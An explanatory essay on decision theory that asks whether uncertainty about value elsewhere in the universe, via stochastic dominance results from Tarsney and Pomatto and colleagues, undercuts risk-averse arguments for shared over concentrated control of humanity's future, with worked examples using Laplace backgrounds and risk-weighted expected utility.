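# Does uncertainty about value elsewhere in the universe cancel risk-based reasons for shared control of the future?

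## What is the risk-based case for shared control of the future?

Shared control of the long-term future, or pluralism, means that many people or groups with different values shape what becomes of humanity over the coming centuries and millennia. Under concentrated control, one person or small group decides this. Many objections to concentrated control concern fairness and legitimacy. A coup, for example, wrongs people even if its leaders go on to govern well. Another objection concerns risk. A sole ruler's values might turn out to be excellent or terrible, nobody can be sure beforehand which, and the result might last as long as humanity does. Someone who dislikes gambling at such stakes may want control spread widely, even if the future would then go somewhat less well on average. The question has practical relevance because *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes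 ways a small group could use AI to seize power.

Whether the objection from risk succeeds is a question for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between options with uncertain results. Decision theorists disagree about how much caution is rational, but nearly all of them accept one modest principle that threatens the objection.

### Two gambles

Suppose someone must choose between two arrangements for the whole long-term future, and that a single number can express how good that future is.

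- Concentrated control, C, yields a future worth 100 or a future worth 0, with equal probability.
- Shared control, P, yields a future worth 40 for certain.

The 100 stands for the future under a ruler with admirable values, and the 0 for a future that contains nothing worth having. The 40 stands for a compromise among many parties, which achieves less than an admirable ruler would but avoids the worst outcome.

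The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For C it is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50, and for P it is 40. An agent who ranks options by expected value alone therefore chooses C.

These numbers are stipulated and aren't based on estimates of how real governments or rulers would perform. In reality, shared control may be no safer than concentrated control, and it may be no worse on average. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses a toy model to show how the number of powerholders could affect both the average outcome and the spread of outcomes. In the model, people with the correct values ("bodhisattvas") compete for distant resources with rivals whose aims conflict with theirs, while everyone else cares little about those resources. The value of the future depends on the number of bodhisattvas as a share of the two groups combined.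 If each group makes up one person in 10,000, a very large body of powerholders will contain about equal numbers of both, and the future will reach about half its possible value. Adding still more powerholders makes that result more predictable without changing its expected value.

At the other end of the scale, shared control also has the higher expected value in the same model. A sole ruler picked at random has a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, so sole rule has an expected value of one ten-thousandth of the maximum. The expected value may be even lower for real seizures of power, because Forethought expects many of them to select for bad rulers.

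Other considerations count against spreading power. If technology ever allows one actor to wreck everything, each additional powerholder raises the chance of including someone who would. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* adds that a majority could ban goods that only a minority values highly, and that groups with different values might threaten one another and carry out the threats. The comparison between C and P leaves these considerations out. In that comparison, concentrated control has higher expected value and shared control is safer, so safety is P's only advantage.

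That restriction matters because caution often needs no special attitude to risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's case of a doctor choosing between three drugs for a patient with a skin complaint. The first drug will relieve the complaint. Of the other two, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. With a utility of 90 for relief, 100 for a cure and −100 for death, the first drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. The doctor should choose the first drug because it is better on average. Some warnings about handing the future to a single ruler similarly rest on the judgement that the bad outcome is so bad, or so likely, that C is worse than P on average. Anyone who accepts that judgement can defend P by expected value. The risk-based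 case proper concerns agents who grant that C is better on average and still prefer P.

### Risk aversion as concave utility

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as averse to risk in some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same expectation. An agent who prefers a sure 50 to C is therefore risk-averse. Preferring P to C takes a stronger aversion, because P has an expected value ten units lower.

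Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice, allows such a preference. It assigns each outcome a utility and ranks options by the average of their utilities, weighted by probability. Utility need not be proportional to value. Wilkinson illustrates this in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* with a choice between two charities. One will certainly cure one person of blindness; the other has a one-in-100 chance of curing 101 people and will otherwise cure nobody. Each cure does the same amount of good, so the gamble has the higher expected value, 1.01 cures against 1. A donor may accept this and still prefer the certain cure. Her utility function then reflects her attitude to risk as well as the amount of good at stake.

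A utility function that represents risk aversion must be concave, meaning that each extra unit of value adds less utility than the one before. The square root function, for example, turns the values 0, 40 and 100 into utilities of 0, about 6.3 and 10. The expected utility of C is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and the expected utility of P is about 6.3, so the agent chooses shared control. Since a sure 25 also has a utility of 5, she regards C as equal to a guaranteed future worth 25, which is half of C's expected value.

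A slightly curved utility function is not enough to make the agent prefer P. If utility is value raised to the power 0.9, C scores about 31.5 and P about 27.7, so the agent takes the gamble. P scores higher only if the exponent is below roughly 0.76. Logic alone cannot rule such functions in or out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a utilitarian who measures the goodness of an outcome by its total welfare can use any utility function that increases with total welfare.

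### Risk-weighted expected utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a different model, risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. It leaves the utilities alone and changes the weight that the agent gives to the probabilities. List an option's possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. Then

REU = u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × r(probability of at least u₂) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × r(probability of at least uₙ).

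The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to reach or exceed. It then adds each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r never decreases, and it runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p for every p, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

A convex risk function, one that curves upward, makes the agent averse to risk. As a benefit occurs in a smaller and smaller portion of the possible states, the agent gives it proportionally less and less weight, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Wilkinson says that Buchak suggests r(p) = p² as a reasonable example. With that function, and with utility equal to value, the two arrangements compare as follows.

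- For C, the worst outcome is 0, and there is a probability of ½ of gaining 100 more. Its REU is 0 + 100 × (½)² = 25.
- For P, the worst outcome is 40 and nothing better is possible. Its REU is 40.

The agent again chooses shared control. Squaring the probabilities amounts to valuing a gamble at the average result of playing it twice, independently, and keeping the worse result. Two plays of C both succeed one time in four, which gives the 25.

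Both models thus value C the same as a sure 25, but for different reasons. With the square root, the agent values additional units less when the future is already very good. With REU, she values every unit equally but gives less weight to the good future because it is the best outcome of a gamble that might have gone badly. A person can have both attitudes at once. As Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, the weight of an outcome in Buchak's theory depends on both its own probability and the probability of getting something strictly better.

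If r(p) is p raised to a power k, the REU agent is risk-averse enough to prefer P whenever k exceeds about 1.32. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, treats 1.5 as a moderate level of risk aversion and illustrates it with a birdwatcher who would rather see 35 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. That birdwatcher would also choose P, since 1.5 is above 1.32.

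Pettigrew also applies the same attitude to risk to humanity's whole future. He compares doing nothing with two donations, one to a charity that lowers the risk of extinction and one to a charity that works for a painless end to the species. One possible future is long and miserable, with most people suffering without relief, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. He gives it a probability of one in ten million and gives a long happy future one in 100,000, with equal and opposite utilities. Under expected utility, the happy future counts a hundred times as much as the miserable one. Under REU with k = 1.5, the miserable future counts for more, with a weight of about 15 in 100 million compared with about three in 100 million for the happy one. The moderately risk-averse agent therefore ranks hastening extinction first, doing nothing second and preventing extinction last.

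Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of the premises, and Pettigrew does not say which conclusion to draw. The result could help the defender of P, because it suggests that C's bad outcome should have a value far below 0, which would strengthen the case against a sole ruler. But anyone who rejects C out of a general aversion to risk has to explain why the same aversion should not lead her to welcome extinction.

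In one respect, a risk-averse approach suits control of the future better than it suits most choices. Everyday gambles recur, so good and bad luck tend to cancel. Wilkinson examines the argument that long runs of choices bring risk-averse agents into line with expected value, and finds that it fails in several kinds of case, including when the stakes are high. In the example of C and P, repetition does change a risk-averse agent's choice, but only after enough plays. An agent with r(p) = p² prefers seven sure payoffs of 40 to seven independent plays of C, but with eight plays she prefers C. Humanity has only one long-term future, so no later plays of the same gamble can make up for a bad ruler.

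### What every theory of risk has in common

Expected value theory, the square-root function and REU don't all rank C and P the same way, but all three rank an option above any option it stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket is not better in every outcome, since the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. But the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 (one half) and a better chance of winning at least $2 (one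 half rather than zero).

Taking the Heads ticket is hard to justify. Because heads and tails are equally likely, one could relabel the sides of the coin so that the Tails ticket pays $2 where the Heads ticket now pays $1. The Tails ticket would then be at least as good however the coin landed. If all that matters about a ticket is how likely it is to deliver each amount, relabelling changes nothing important, so the Tails ticket was already the better choice. Tarsney reports that no widely discussed normative theory of choice permits an agent to take a dominated option. An agent can accept this principle however cautious or reckless she is.

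The principle is also weak. It does not require anyone to prefer an even chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten, although most people would think the first clearly better. It does not require a preference between C and P either.

| Level of value | Chance that P reaches it | Chance that C reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 40 | 100% | 50% |
| At least 100 | 0% | 50% |

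P gives the better chance of reaching 40 and C the better chance of reaching 100, so neither dominates the other. A cautious agent may therefore choose P, and a bold one C, without violating the principle. If we consider only the outcomes of C and P, it is at least permissible to favor shared control because of risk.

### Background value and two kinds of risk aversion

If the agent cares about the total value in the world, C and P cover only part of it. Past lives have already gone well or badly, and there may be inhabited planets in galaxies that nobody from Earth will ever reach. Background value is all the value in the universe that the present choice does not affect. The local payoff is the value that does depend on the choice, which here is 40, 100 or 0.

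Tarsney, who calls the local payoff the "simple payoff", introduces the distinction with a young woman investing for retirement. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which will be the value of her new shares plus the value of everything else she owns, and she is unsure about both. The value of the world has the same structure, assuming that local payoff and background value add up and that information about one would not change the agent's beliefs about the other. Background uncertainty is the agent's probability distribution over background value.

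Even a known amount of background value can change a risk-averse choice. Suppose that the rest of the universe certainly contains 100 units. The total is then 140 under P, and 200 or 100 under C. The square-root agent assigns P a utility of about 11.8 and C an expected utility of about 12.1, so she switches to concentrated control. Any background above 22.5 units is enough to make her switch. The REU agent still chooses P, because adding 100 to both options gives them scores of 140 and 125. Dominance relations also stay the same, because a fixed amount shifts both columns of the table equally. Uncertainty about the background is more powerful than a known amount because it can create dominance where there was none, and the REU agent must also respect dominance.

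All of this matters only to an agent who is risk averse about total value. Greaves and colleagues distinguish two things people may mean when they call themselves risk averse about doing good.

- Universe-wide risk aversion is aversion to risk in the total value of the world.
- Difference-making risk aversion is aversion to risk in how much better the world is than it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

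Their example is a donor, Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and two promising charities to choose from. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good. If he gives everything to one, his money has a 50% chance of achieving nothing, whereas splitting it could lower that chance to perhaps 25%. Splitting makes sense if Mustafa wants to be confident that he himself achieves something. It has no similar appeal if he cares about how well the world goes overall, since his $1,000 is a tiny part of what determines that. Greaves and colleagues argue that difference-making preferences conflict with pure benevolence, but they leave open whether other moral considerations could support them.

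In the case of C and P, suppose the future would be worth 0 if the agent did nothing. The difference she makes is then 40 under P, and 100 or 0 under C, whatever the rest of the universe contains. Background value is the same whether or not she acts, so it cancels when she subtracts the value of the universe if she does nothing from its value if she acts. A universe-wide agent does not make this subtraction, so each of her figures includes an unknown and possibly enormous amount of background value.

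This result depends on the baseline, which is what happens if the agent does nothing. Suppose instead that a sole ruler will take over unless the agent intervenes, and that the ruler's values are the same whether or not she does. Leaving C in place then certainly makes no difference. Securing P makes the world better by 40 if the ruler would have been bad and worse by 60 if the ruler would have been good. An agent averse to risk in the difference she makes would now leave C in place. Difference-making risk aversion therefore supports shared control only against some baselines, and a defender of P who relies on it has to specify the baseline.

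Tarsney proves general results about how background uncertainty produces stochastic dominance. His paper does not discuss who should control the future, so applying his results to C and P is a further inference. The claim to test is that, for an agent who is uncertain enough about background value, C stochastically dominates P, so she must choose C if she cares about the total value of the world, however risk-averse she is. If that is right, universe-wide risk aversion gives her no reason to prefer shared control, though difference-making risk aversion still may.

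## How can uncertainty about value elsewhere make the riskier option dominant?

Adding the same unknown quantity to both options changes their chances of reaching each level of *total* value, and stochastic dominance depends on those chances. Tarsney explains the effect with a simpler choice than the one between C and P.

### The Basic Gamble

An agent can do nothing or take an action that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. All the lives have equal value, and nothing else matters to the choice. Tarsney calls the action the Basic Gamble. Counted in lives, its value is +2 or −1, so its expected value is ½, while doing nothing has a certain value of 0. On local payoffs alone, neither option dominates the other, as with C and P.

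Suppose the agent is unsure about background value. A curve can represent her uncertainty, with the area under it over any range giving the probability that background value falls in that range. If she does nothing, the same curve describes the total. If she gambles, drawing the curve for the total takes four steps.

1. Make two copies of the background curve and halve the height of each, because each outcome of the gamble has a probability of one half.
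2. Slide one copy two units to the right, for the two lives saved.
3. Slide the other copy one unit to the left, for the death.
4. Add the two copies together.

The gamble dominates if, for every level x, the new curve has at least as much area to the right of x as the old curve, and has more for at least one x.

The gamble affects whether the total reaches x only when the background lands close to x. If the background is up to two units short of x, winning brings the total to at least x, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x by half the probability that the background falls in that range. If the background is at x or less than one unit above it, losing brings the total below x, so the gamble lowers the chance by half the probability of that range.

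Tarsney draws the example with a Cauchy distribution, a single-peaked curve with very heavy tails, centred on 0 and with a scale of 10. At the level −8, the gain is about 1.8 percentage points and the loss is about 1.0. At the level 17, they are about 0.9 and 0.4. The gamble does better at these levels and at every other.

When the background's probability curve is nearly flat around x, the probability in a narrow strip is proportional to the strip's width. The comparison is then between ½ × 2 and ½ × 1, the same comparison of possible gain and loss that determines the gamble's expected value. A widely spread background is nearly flat, relative to its own height, over any stretch a few units long, so the same comparison applies at every level of total value.

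The gamble can fail to dominate only where the curve is steep. To the right of the peak, the gamble wins because the strip below x is both wider and taller than the strip above it. To the left of the peak, the curve is climbing, so the strip above x is taller. The gamble still wins there if the curve's height never changes by more than a factor of two over any stretch three units long, because the strip below x is then twice as wide as the other and at least half as tall.

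### A sufficient condition and a necessary one

Tarsney generalises this reasoning to any two options with finitely many possible local payoffs. For options i and j, let Δ(x) be the probability that i yields a local payoff of at least x, minus the probability that j does. Where Δ(x) is positive, i is more likely than j to yield at least x. Δ⁺ is the positive part of this function, and Δ⁻ is the size of its negative part.

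For C and P, we can find the function by comparing their chances of reaching each level of local value. C's chance is ½ lower than P's for every level above 0 and up to 40, and ½ higher for every level above 40 and up to 100. The area of Δ⁺, which Tarsney calls the expectational upside of choosing C, is ½ × 60 = 30. The area of Δ⁻, the downside, is ½ × 40 = 20. C's expected value exceeds P's by the difference, 10.

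His first theorem gives a condition that guarantees dominance, where β is the background curve:

∫Δ⁺(x) dx / ∫Δ⁻(x) dx > rate(i, j, β) ⇒ i stochastically dominates j.

The rate is the largest factor by which the height of the background curve changes between any two points no farther apart than the best and worst local payoffs. Option i dominates j if the ratio of upside to downside is greater than this rate. The Basic Gamble has an upside of 1, a downside of ½ and a range of 3, so i dominates j if the curve's height always changes by less than a factor of two over three units.

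The proof uses the fact that switching from j to i changes the chance of reaching a given total by a weighted sum of the values of Δ, where the weights are the heights of the background curve. If all the weights were equal, the sum would have the same sign as the difference in expected value. Unequal weights discount some parts of the sum relative to others, but never by more than the rate. If the upside exceeds the downside by a factor greater than the rate, it therefore outweighs the downside even under the least favourable weighting.

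Tarsney calls this result the Upper Bound Theorem in the 2019 version of the paper and the Sufficiency Theorem in the August 2020 version. The formula is the same in both.

The theorem applies in full only when the background has large tails, meaning tails that fall off no faster than exponentially. Formally, Tarsney requires an upper bound on |β′(x)|/β(x), the speed at which the curve's height changes relative to the height itself. The rate is then finite for any pair of options, and stretching the curve sideways can bring the rate arbitrarily close to 1. An option with the higher expected value has an upside-to-downside ratio above 1, so it dominates once the curve is stretched enough, while an option with the lower expected value never dominates.

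The background distribution need not be extremely wide compared with the payoffs. Suppose its middle half is ten times as wide as the range of local payoffs. The rate is then about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, and about 1.22 for a Cauchy distribution. The ratio for C over P is 30/20, or 1.5, which passes easily in both cases.

The second theorem, called the Lower Bound Theorem in 2019 and the Necessity Theorem in 2020, gives a condition that dominance cannot do without:

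i stochastically dominates j ⇒ maxₓ Δ(x) > maxₓ ∫Δ⁻(x − y) β(y) dy.

The left side is the most that i raises the chance of reaching any level of local payoff. The right side is the most that i's downside alone lowers the chance of reaching any level of total value. The benefit at any level of total value is a weighted average of the values of Δ⁺, so it cannot exceed the left side. If the harm at some level exceeds the left side, i gives a worse chance of reaching that level and cannot dominate.

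C and P always satisfy this second condition when the background is Laplace or Cauchy. The left side is ½, and the right side is ½ multiplied by the probability that the background falls in its most likely 40-unit interval, which is always below 1 for these distributions. The condition matters for long shots, where the left side is tiny.

### Some noise always suffices

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz found the same phenomenon independently and proved a result that covers more gambles. Theorem 1 of their paper, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2019), applies to any two gambles X and Y with finite expectations. If X has the higher expectation, there is some random quantity Z, independent of both, such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. The converse also holds when Z has a finite expectation.

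Two consequences matter for control of the future. First, for any finite list of gambles with different expectations (and well-behaved tails), a single source of noise can make dominance rank the whole list by expected value. Second, if Z makes X dominant, so does Z plus any further independent uncertainty. So if an agent is already unsure enough for C to dominate P, C will still dominate P after she discovers another independent source of uncertainty about the universe.

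The theorem is weaker than Tarsney's in one respect. It guarantees that a suitable Z exists, and the proof constructs one to fit the two gambles, but an agent's actual uncertainty may differ greatly from it. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2023) mostly removes this limitation. It shows that for any two bounded gambles with different expectations, every background with thick enough tails on both sides makes the gamble with the higher expectation dominant.

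Many cautious people would refuse a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 at even odds, although its expected value is $1. Pomatto and colleagues construct background noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 under which accepting the bet dominates refusing it. They regard risks of that size as realistic for someone who might lose a job or whose house might change in value. For a bet that wins $100 or loses $50, the noise they construct has a standard deviation of $4,551.

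A second theorem in the same paper covers gambles X and Y with equal expectations. If X has the lower variance, some independent noise Z makes X + Z second-order stochastically dominate Y + Z, which means that every agent with an increasing, concave utility function weakly prefers X + Z. *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance* (Guan, Zou and Hu, 2026) extends this result to higher moments. For example, when two gambles have the same mean and variance, adding independent noise can make the one with the higher average cube dominate in a third-order sense, and similar results hold for higher powers.

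In these results, lower variance breaks ties between options with equal expected value. C and P have different expected values, so the first theorem is the one that applies.

### Why the tails must be thick

A wide range of possible background value is not enough by itself to make C dominant. Suppose the agent is certain that background value lies between −1,000 and 1,000. The total is then at least −960 under P but could be as low as −1,000 under C, so C cannot dominate. The same would be true if the limits were plus and minus a trillion.

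A normal distribution has no limits, but its tails thin out ever faster, which also prevents C from dominating. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000, ten times the value of the best future under C, then C has a better chance than P of reaching any given level down to about 8,200 units below the mean. Below that, P has the better chance. The probability of a total that low is less than one in a quadrillion, but dominance requires C to be at least as good as P at every level.

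Pomatto and colleagues give a general argument about the best outcomes of a gamble. Its mirror image, about the worst outcomes, applies to C and P. Each total value v gets a penalty of e^(−tv), where t is a positive number, so the penalty climbs steeply as v gets worse. If C dominates P, C's average penalty cannot be higher than P's. Since the background is independent of the local payoff, the average penalty for the total is the average for the local payoff multiplied by the average for the background.

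C has a 50% chance of a local payoff of 0, which has a penalty of 1, so its average penalty is always more than ½. P's average penalty is exp(−40t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows, so C's is higher when t is large enough. If the background's average penalty is finite, multiplying both averages by it preserves that order, and C cannot dominate P. C can dominate only if the background's average penalty is infinite for every such t, which requires a thick left tail.

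The thick-tailed component of the noise can have as small a share of the probability as one likes, provided that the normal component is wide enough. In the $12 bet, the noise is a mixture that gives 99% of its weight to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $3,500.

Mu and colleagues consider whether so much should depend on such remote possibilities. An agent who ranks gambles solely by their worst possible outcome would refuse any bet that extends a bounded background downward, however favourable the bet or unlikely the loss. They find it implausible that anyone would refuse a very favourable small gamble for that reason, and an unbounded background excludes such preferences from the comparison. For less extreme theories of risk, the far tail may matter little, and these theories can agree with expected value well before the riskier option becomes dominant.

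### How wide must the background be for C to dominate P?

These results apply directly to C and P, although the inference appears in none of the papers. Suppose the background value follows a Laplace distribution with scale b. Its density has a sharp peak and falls by a factor of e for every b units on either side. We can set the peak at 0 because moving it adds the same fixed amount of value to both options, which doesn't affect dominance.

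Under Tarsney's sufficient condition, C dominates whenever exp(100/b) is less than 1.5, which happens once b exceeds about 247. Here 1.5 is the ratio of upside to downside, and exp(100/b) is the largest factor by which the height of a Laplace curve can change over 100 units, the span of the local payoffs.

That figure is higher than it need be, because the theorem allows for the least favourable weighting throughout. The exact figure comes from the left tail. For any v below 0, the probability that the background falls short of v is ½ exp(v/b). Now take a level x no higher than 0. Under P, the total misses x if the background is below x − 40. Under C, it misses x if the background is below x − 100 and the ruler is good, or below x and the ruler is bad. C is therefore less likely to miss x if

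½ × ½ exp((x − 100)/b) + ½ × ½ exp(x/b) < ½ exp((x − 40)/b).

Dividing both sides by ½ exp(x/b) leaves

½ × (exp(−100/b) + 1) < exp(−40/b).

The level x has cancelled, so the same test applies to every level in the left tail. C passes if the average of exp(−C/b) is below exp(−40/b). With b = 100, the average is 0.684 and exp(−40/b) is 0.670, so C fails. With b = 150, they are 0.757 and 0.766, so C passes. The two are equal when b is about 121.6.

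It remains to check the other levels.

- **From 0 to 40.** Here x lies to the right of the peak, and the background is less likely to fall short of x than the left-tail formula would imply. That helps C, because falling short of x matters only under a bad ruler.
- **From 40 to 100.** C is ahead at both ends of this range. Plotted against x, its lead curves downward throughout, so it cannot dip below zero in between.
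- **Above 100.** C is ahead if the average of exp(C/b) is greater than exp(40/b). This is true for every b, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, which is exp(50/b).

So with a Laplace background, only the left tail can prevent C from dominating. The table below gives the chance that total value reaches each level for two backgrounds, one just too narrow for C to dominate and one wide enough.

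| Level of total value | P, b = 100 | C, b = 100 | P, b = 150 | C, b = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least −100 | 87.7% | 87.4% | 80.3% | 80.6% |
| At least 0 | 66.5% | 65.8% | 61.7% | 62.2% |
| At least 40 | 50.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| At least 100 | 27.4% | 34.2% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| At least 300 | 3.7% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 10.0% |

In the first row, the gamble on a single ruler (C) surprisingly gives better protection against a very bad total than the compromise (P). The difference depends on two ranges of the background. If the background lies between −200 and −140, a good ruler brings the total up to at least −100, but the compromise, worth 40, does not. If it lies between −140 and −100, the compromise is enough, but a bad ruler is not. When b = 150, the background has a 6.5% chance of falling in the first range and a 6.0% chance of falling in the second, so C does better. When b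 = 100, the left tail is steeper and the chances are 5.6% and 6.1%, so P does better.

A theorem by Mu and colleagues confirms the figure of 121.6. Because P is certain, choosing C over P amounts to accepting a bet that wins 60 or loses 40 relative to P. The theorem uses Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano's index of riskiness, which assigns a bet X with a positive expectation the number R that makes the average of exp(−X/R) equal to 1. Mu and colleagues prove that accepting the bet dominates refusing it if R is no greater than the background's exponential size, a measure of how thick its left tail is. They also prove that no smaller size would be enough for every bet of that riskiness. The bet here has a riskiness of about 121.6, and a Laplace distribution has an exponential size of b, so C dominates P if b is at least about 121.6.

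The shape of the noise matters a lot. The bet that wins $12 or loses $10 has a riskiness of about 60, so by the same test, Laplace background noise with a standard deviation of about $85 makes it dominant. The mostly normal noise that Pomatto and colleagues constructed had a standard deviation of $3,525.

Riskiness grows in proportion to the stakes, so if every value in the choice between C and P were a million times larger, b would have to be a million times larger too. The width of the background therefore matters only relative to the stakes, and here b must be about 1.2 times the value of the best future that a sole ruler could bring about. A few hundred dollars of uncertainty is easily wide enough for a ten-dollar bet. Whether anyone's uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide enough for a choice about the whole future of humanity is a separate, empirical question.

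The threshold also rises as C's lead in expected value shrinks. If P were worth 45, b would have to be about 248, and if P were worth 49, it would have to be about 1,250. Defenders of shared control can therefore appeal to risk in more cases if they can show that its expected value is only slightly lower.

Mu and colleagues argue that an agent with constant absolute risk aversion is only an apparent exception. Her utility function is −exp(−tv), so independent background value doesn't change how she ranks two gambles as long as her expected utilities are finite. If she prefers P to C when she considers them alone, she still prefers P with such a background. But once the background is thick-tailed enough for C to dominate, her expected utility is minus infinity under both options. Expected utility then doesn't rank them, so it gives her no reason to choose the dominated option.

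Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler found that 71% of a group of clients at a US bank, whose median wealth was above $10 million, turned down a hypothetical bet with equal chances of winning $550 and losing $500. If their uncertainty about their wealth followed a Laplace distribution, a standard deviation of $7,785 would have made the bet dominant, and investors this rich face much more uncertainty than that. Mu and colleagues argue that people who refuse such bets must either be violating dominance or be considering the bet in isolation, which economists call narrow framing. An agent who prefers P when b is above 121.6 faces a similar choice. If she cares only about total value, greater caution cannot justify her preference, and she must either reject the dominance principle or ignore the background.

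### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

How closely dominance follows expected value depends on the gamble. Tarsney compares two variants of the Basic Gamble under a Laplace background with a scale of about 167, which puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the centre. In the first variant, the action causes one death with probability ½, saves two lives with probability p, and otherwise has no effect. It has a higher expected value than doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. Caution can therefore justify rejecting the action despite its higher expected value only in the narrow range between these thresholds.

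The second variant saves 2,000 lives instead of two. Expected value now favours the action when p is above 0.00025, but dominance requires p to be above about 0.0030, twelve times as high. Between these two thresholds, an agent may either take the gamble or decline it.

The left tail again explains the difference. Consider a very low level x. The possible death pulls the total below x if the background lies within one unit above x. The possible rescue lifts the total above x if the background lies within 2,000 units below x. With a scale of 167, that range contains almost all of the probability below x, so a larger rescue would barely increase the chance of lifting the total above x. If the action might save two billion lives, expected value would favour it at a probability of one in four billion, but dominance would still require a probability of about 0.0030. Expected value rises without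 limit as the rescue grows, but the chance of lifting the total above x cannot exceed the chance that the total would otherwise have been below it.

Heavier tails do not close the gap. When Tarsney repeats the calculation with a Cauchy background that has the same 95% interval, the two thresholds rise to about 0.260 and 0.0095. The Cauchy distribution has more of its probability near the centre, so it is narrower than the original background across most of its range.

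The Lower Bound Theorem shows that, in general, an option that is better on average cannot stay dominant if it becomes too much of a long shot. Dividing the probability of its prize by some number and multiplying the prize by the same number leaves its expected value unchanged. But as that number grows, the left side of the theorem's inequality shrinks towards zero while the right side does not, so dominance eventually fails. In a choice between saving one life for certain and a small chance of saving an astronomical number, Tarsney finds that the cut-off probability is roughly one divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution. If that width is a billion lives, dominance cannot require the agent to choose a chance much smaller than one in a billion, however large the prize.

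This offers an answer to Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you doubt him, he raises the promise until its expected value exceeds what the wallet holds, so an agent who maximizes expected value may have to hand it over. Tarsney points out that an agent guided only by dominance can refuse once her confidence in the promise is below the cut-off, however large the reward. He thinks critics are more likely to object that dominance still requires too much, since a one-in-a-billion chance already seems too remote to act on. He replies that the arguments against choosing dominated options are much stronger than anyone's intuitions about small probabilities.

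C, with its even odds, is far from this exception, but other versions of concentrated control might be close to it. Suppose a sole ruler had a one-in-100 chance of producing a future worth 5,000 and otherwise produced a future worth 0. The expected value would still be 50, against 40 for P. The Lower Bound Theorem rules out dominance unless b is above roughly 1,970, and the Upper Bound Theorem guarantees dominance if b is above roughly 22,200. The exact threshold is about 10,700, nearly 90 times the figure for C. If the chance of a good ruler were one in 10,000, as for a randomly chosen ruler in Forethought's toy model, b would have to be above about 400,000, no matter how valuable the good future was.

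Small chances of enormous losses have a similar effect. Suppose the ruler has a 99% chance of producing a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of producing a tyranny worth −4,900. The expected value is again 50. The Lower Bound Theorem doesn't help here, because its condition is met at every b, but the riskiness test gives a threshold of about 14,000. Below that threshold, an agent who cares only about total value may still prefer shared control to avoid the risk of tyranny, even though the gamble has a higher expected value.

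## When do risk-averse theories start to agree with expected value?

If the background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 121.6 or more, C dominates P, so every agent who respects dominance and cares only about total value must choose C. With a narrower background, neither option dominates, so the choice depends on which theory of risk the agent accepts. As the background widens, some quite cautious agents switch from P to C at scales far below 121.6.

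### The worse of two universes

An REU agent with r(p) = p² values a gamble at the average of the lower result from two independent plays. The lower result is at least x only when both results are, which has a probability equal to the square of the probability that a single play yields at least x. REU weights an improvement up to x by this same squared probability, so adding up the weighted improvements gives the average of the lower result.

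The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them, so

REU(X) = E[X] − ½ E|X₁ − X₂|.

The agent starts from expected value and subtracts a penalty equal to half the average gap between two plays. Two plays of C differ by 100 half the time, so the average gap is 50 and the penalty is 25.

Background value changes the penalty. The agent now compares two independent draws of the whole universe, each with its own background and, under C, its own ruler. Let D be the difference between the two background values. Under P, the gap between the draws is |D|. Under C, the two rulers are equally good half the time, and the gap is again |D|. The other half of the time one ruler is good and the other bad, which shifts the difference by 100 in one direction or the other. Compared with P, C therefore has an extra penalty of

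¼ × (E|D + 100| − E|D|).

C's expected value is 10 higher, so the agent chooses C once the extra penalty falls below 10. For a Laplace background with scale b, E|D| is 3b/2 and E|D + 100| is 100 + ½b(3 + 100/b) exp(−100/b). The extra penalty falls to 10 when b is about 53, less than half the scale needed for dominance.

| Scale of the background (b) | Extra penalty on C | What C adds, after the penalty | What P adds |
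|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 40 |
| 25 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 40 |
| 53 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 44.1 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 40 |

When the background is narrow, the worse of the two universes is usually the one with the worse ruler, so the agent gives bad rulers extra weight. When the background is wide, it nearly always determines which universe is worse. The ruler in the worse universe is then almost as likely to be good as bad, so the agent values C at close to its average. She is just as cautious, but mostly about background value, which her choice can't change.

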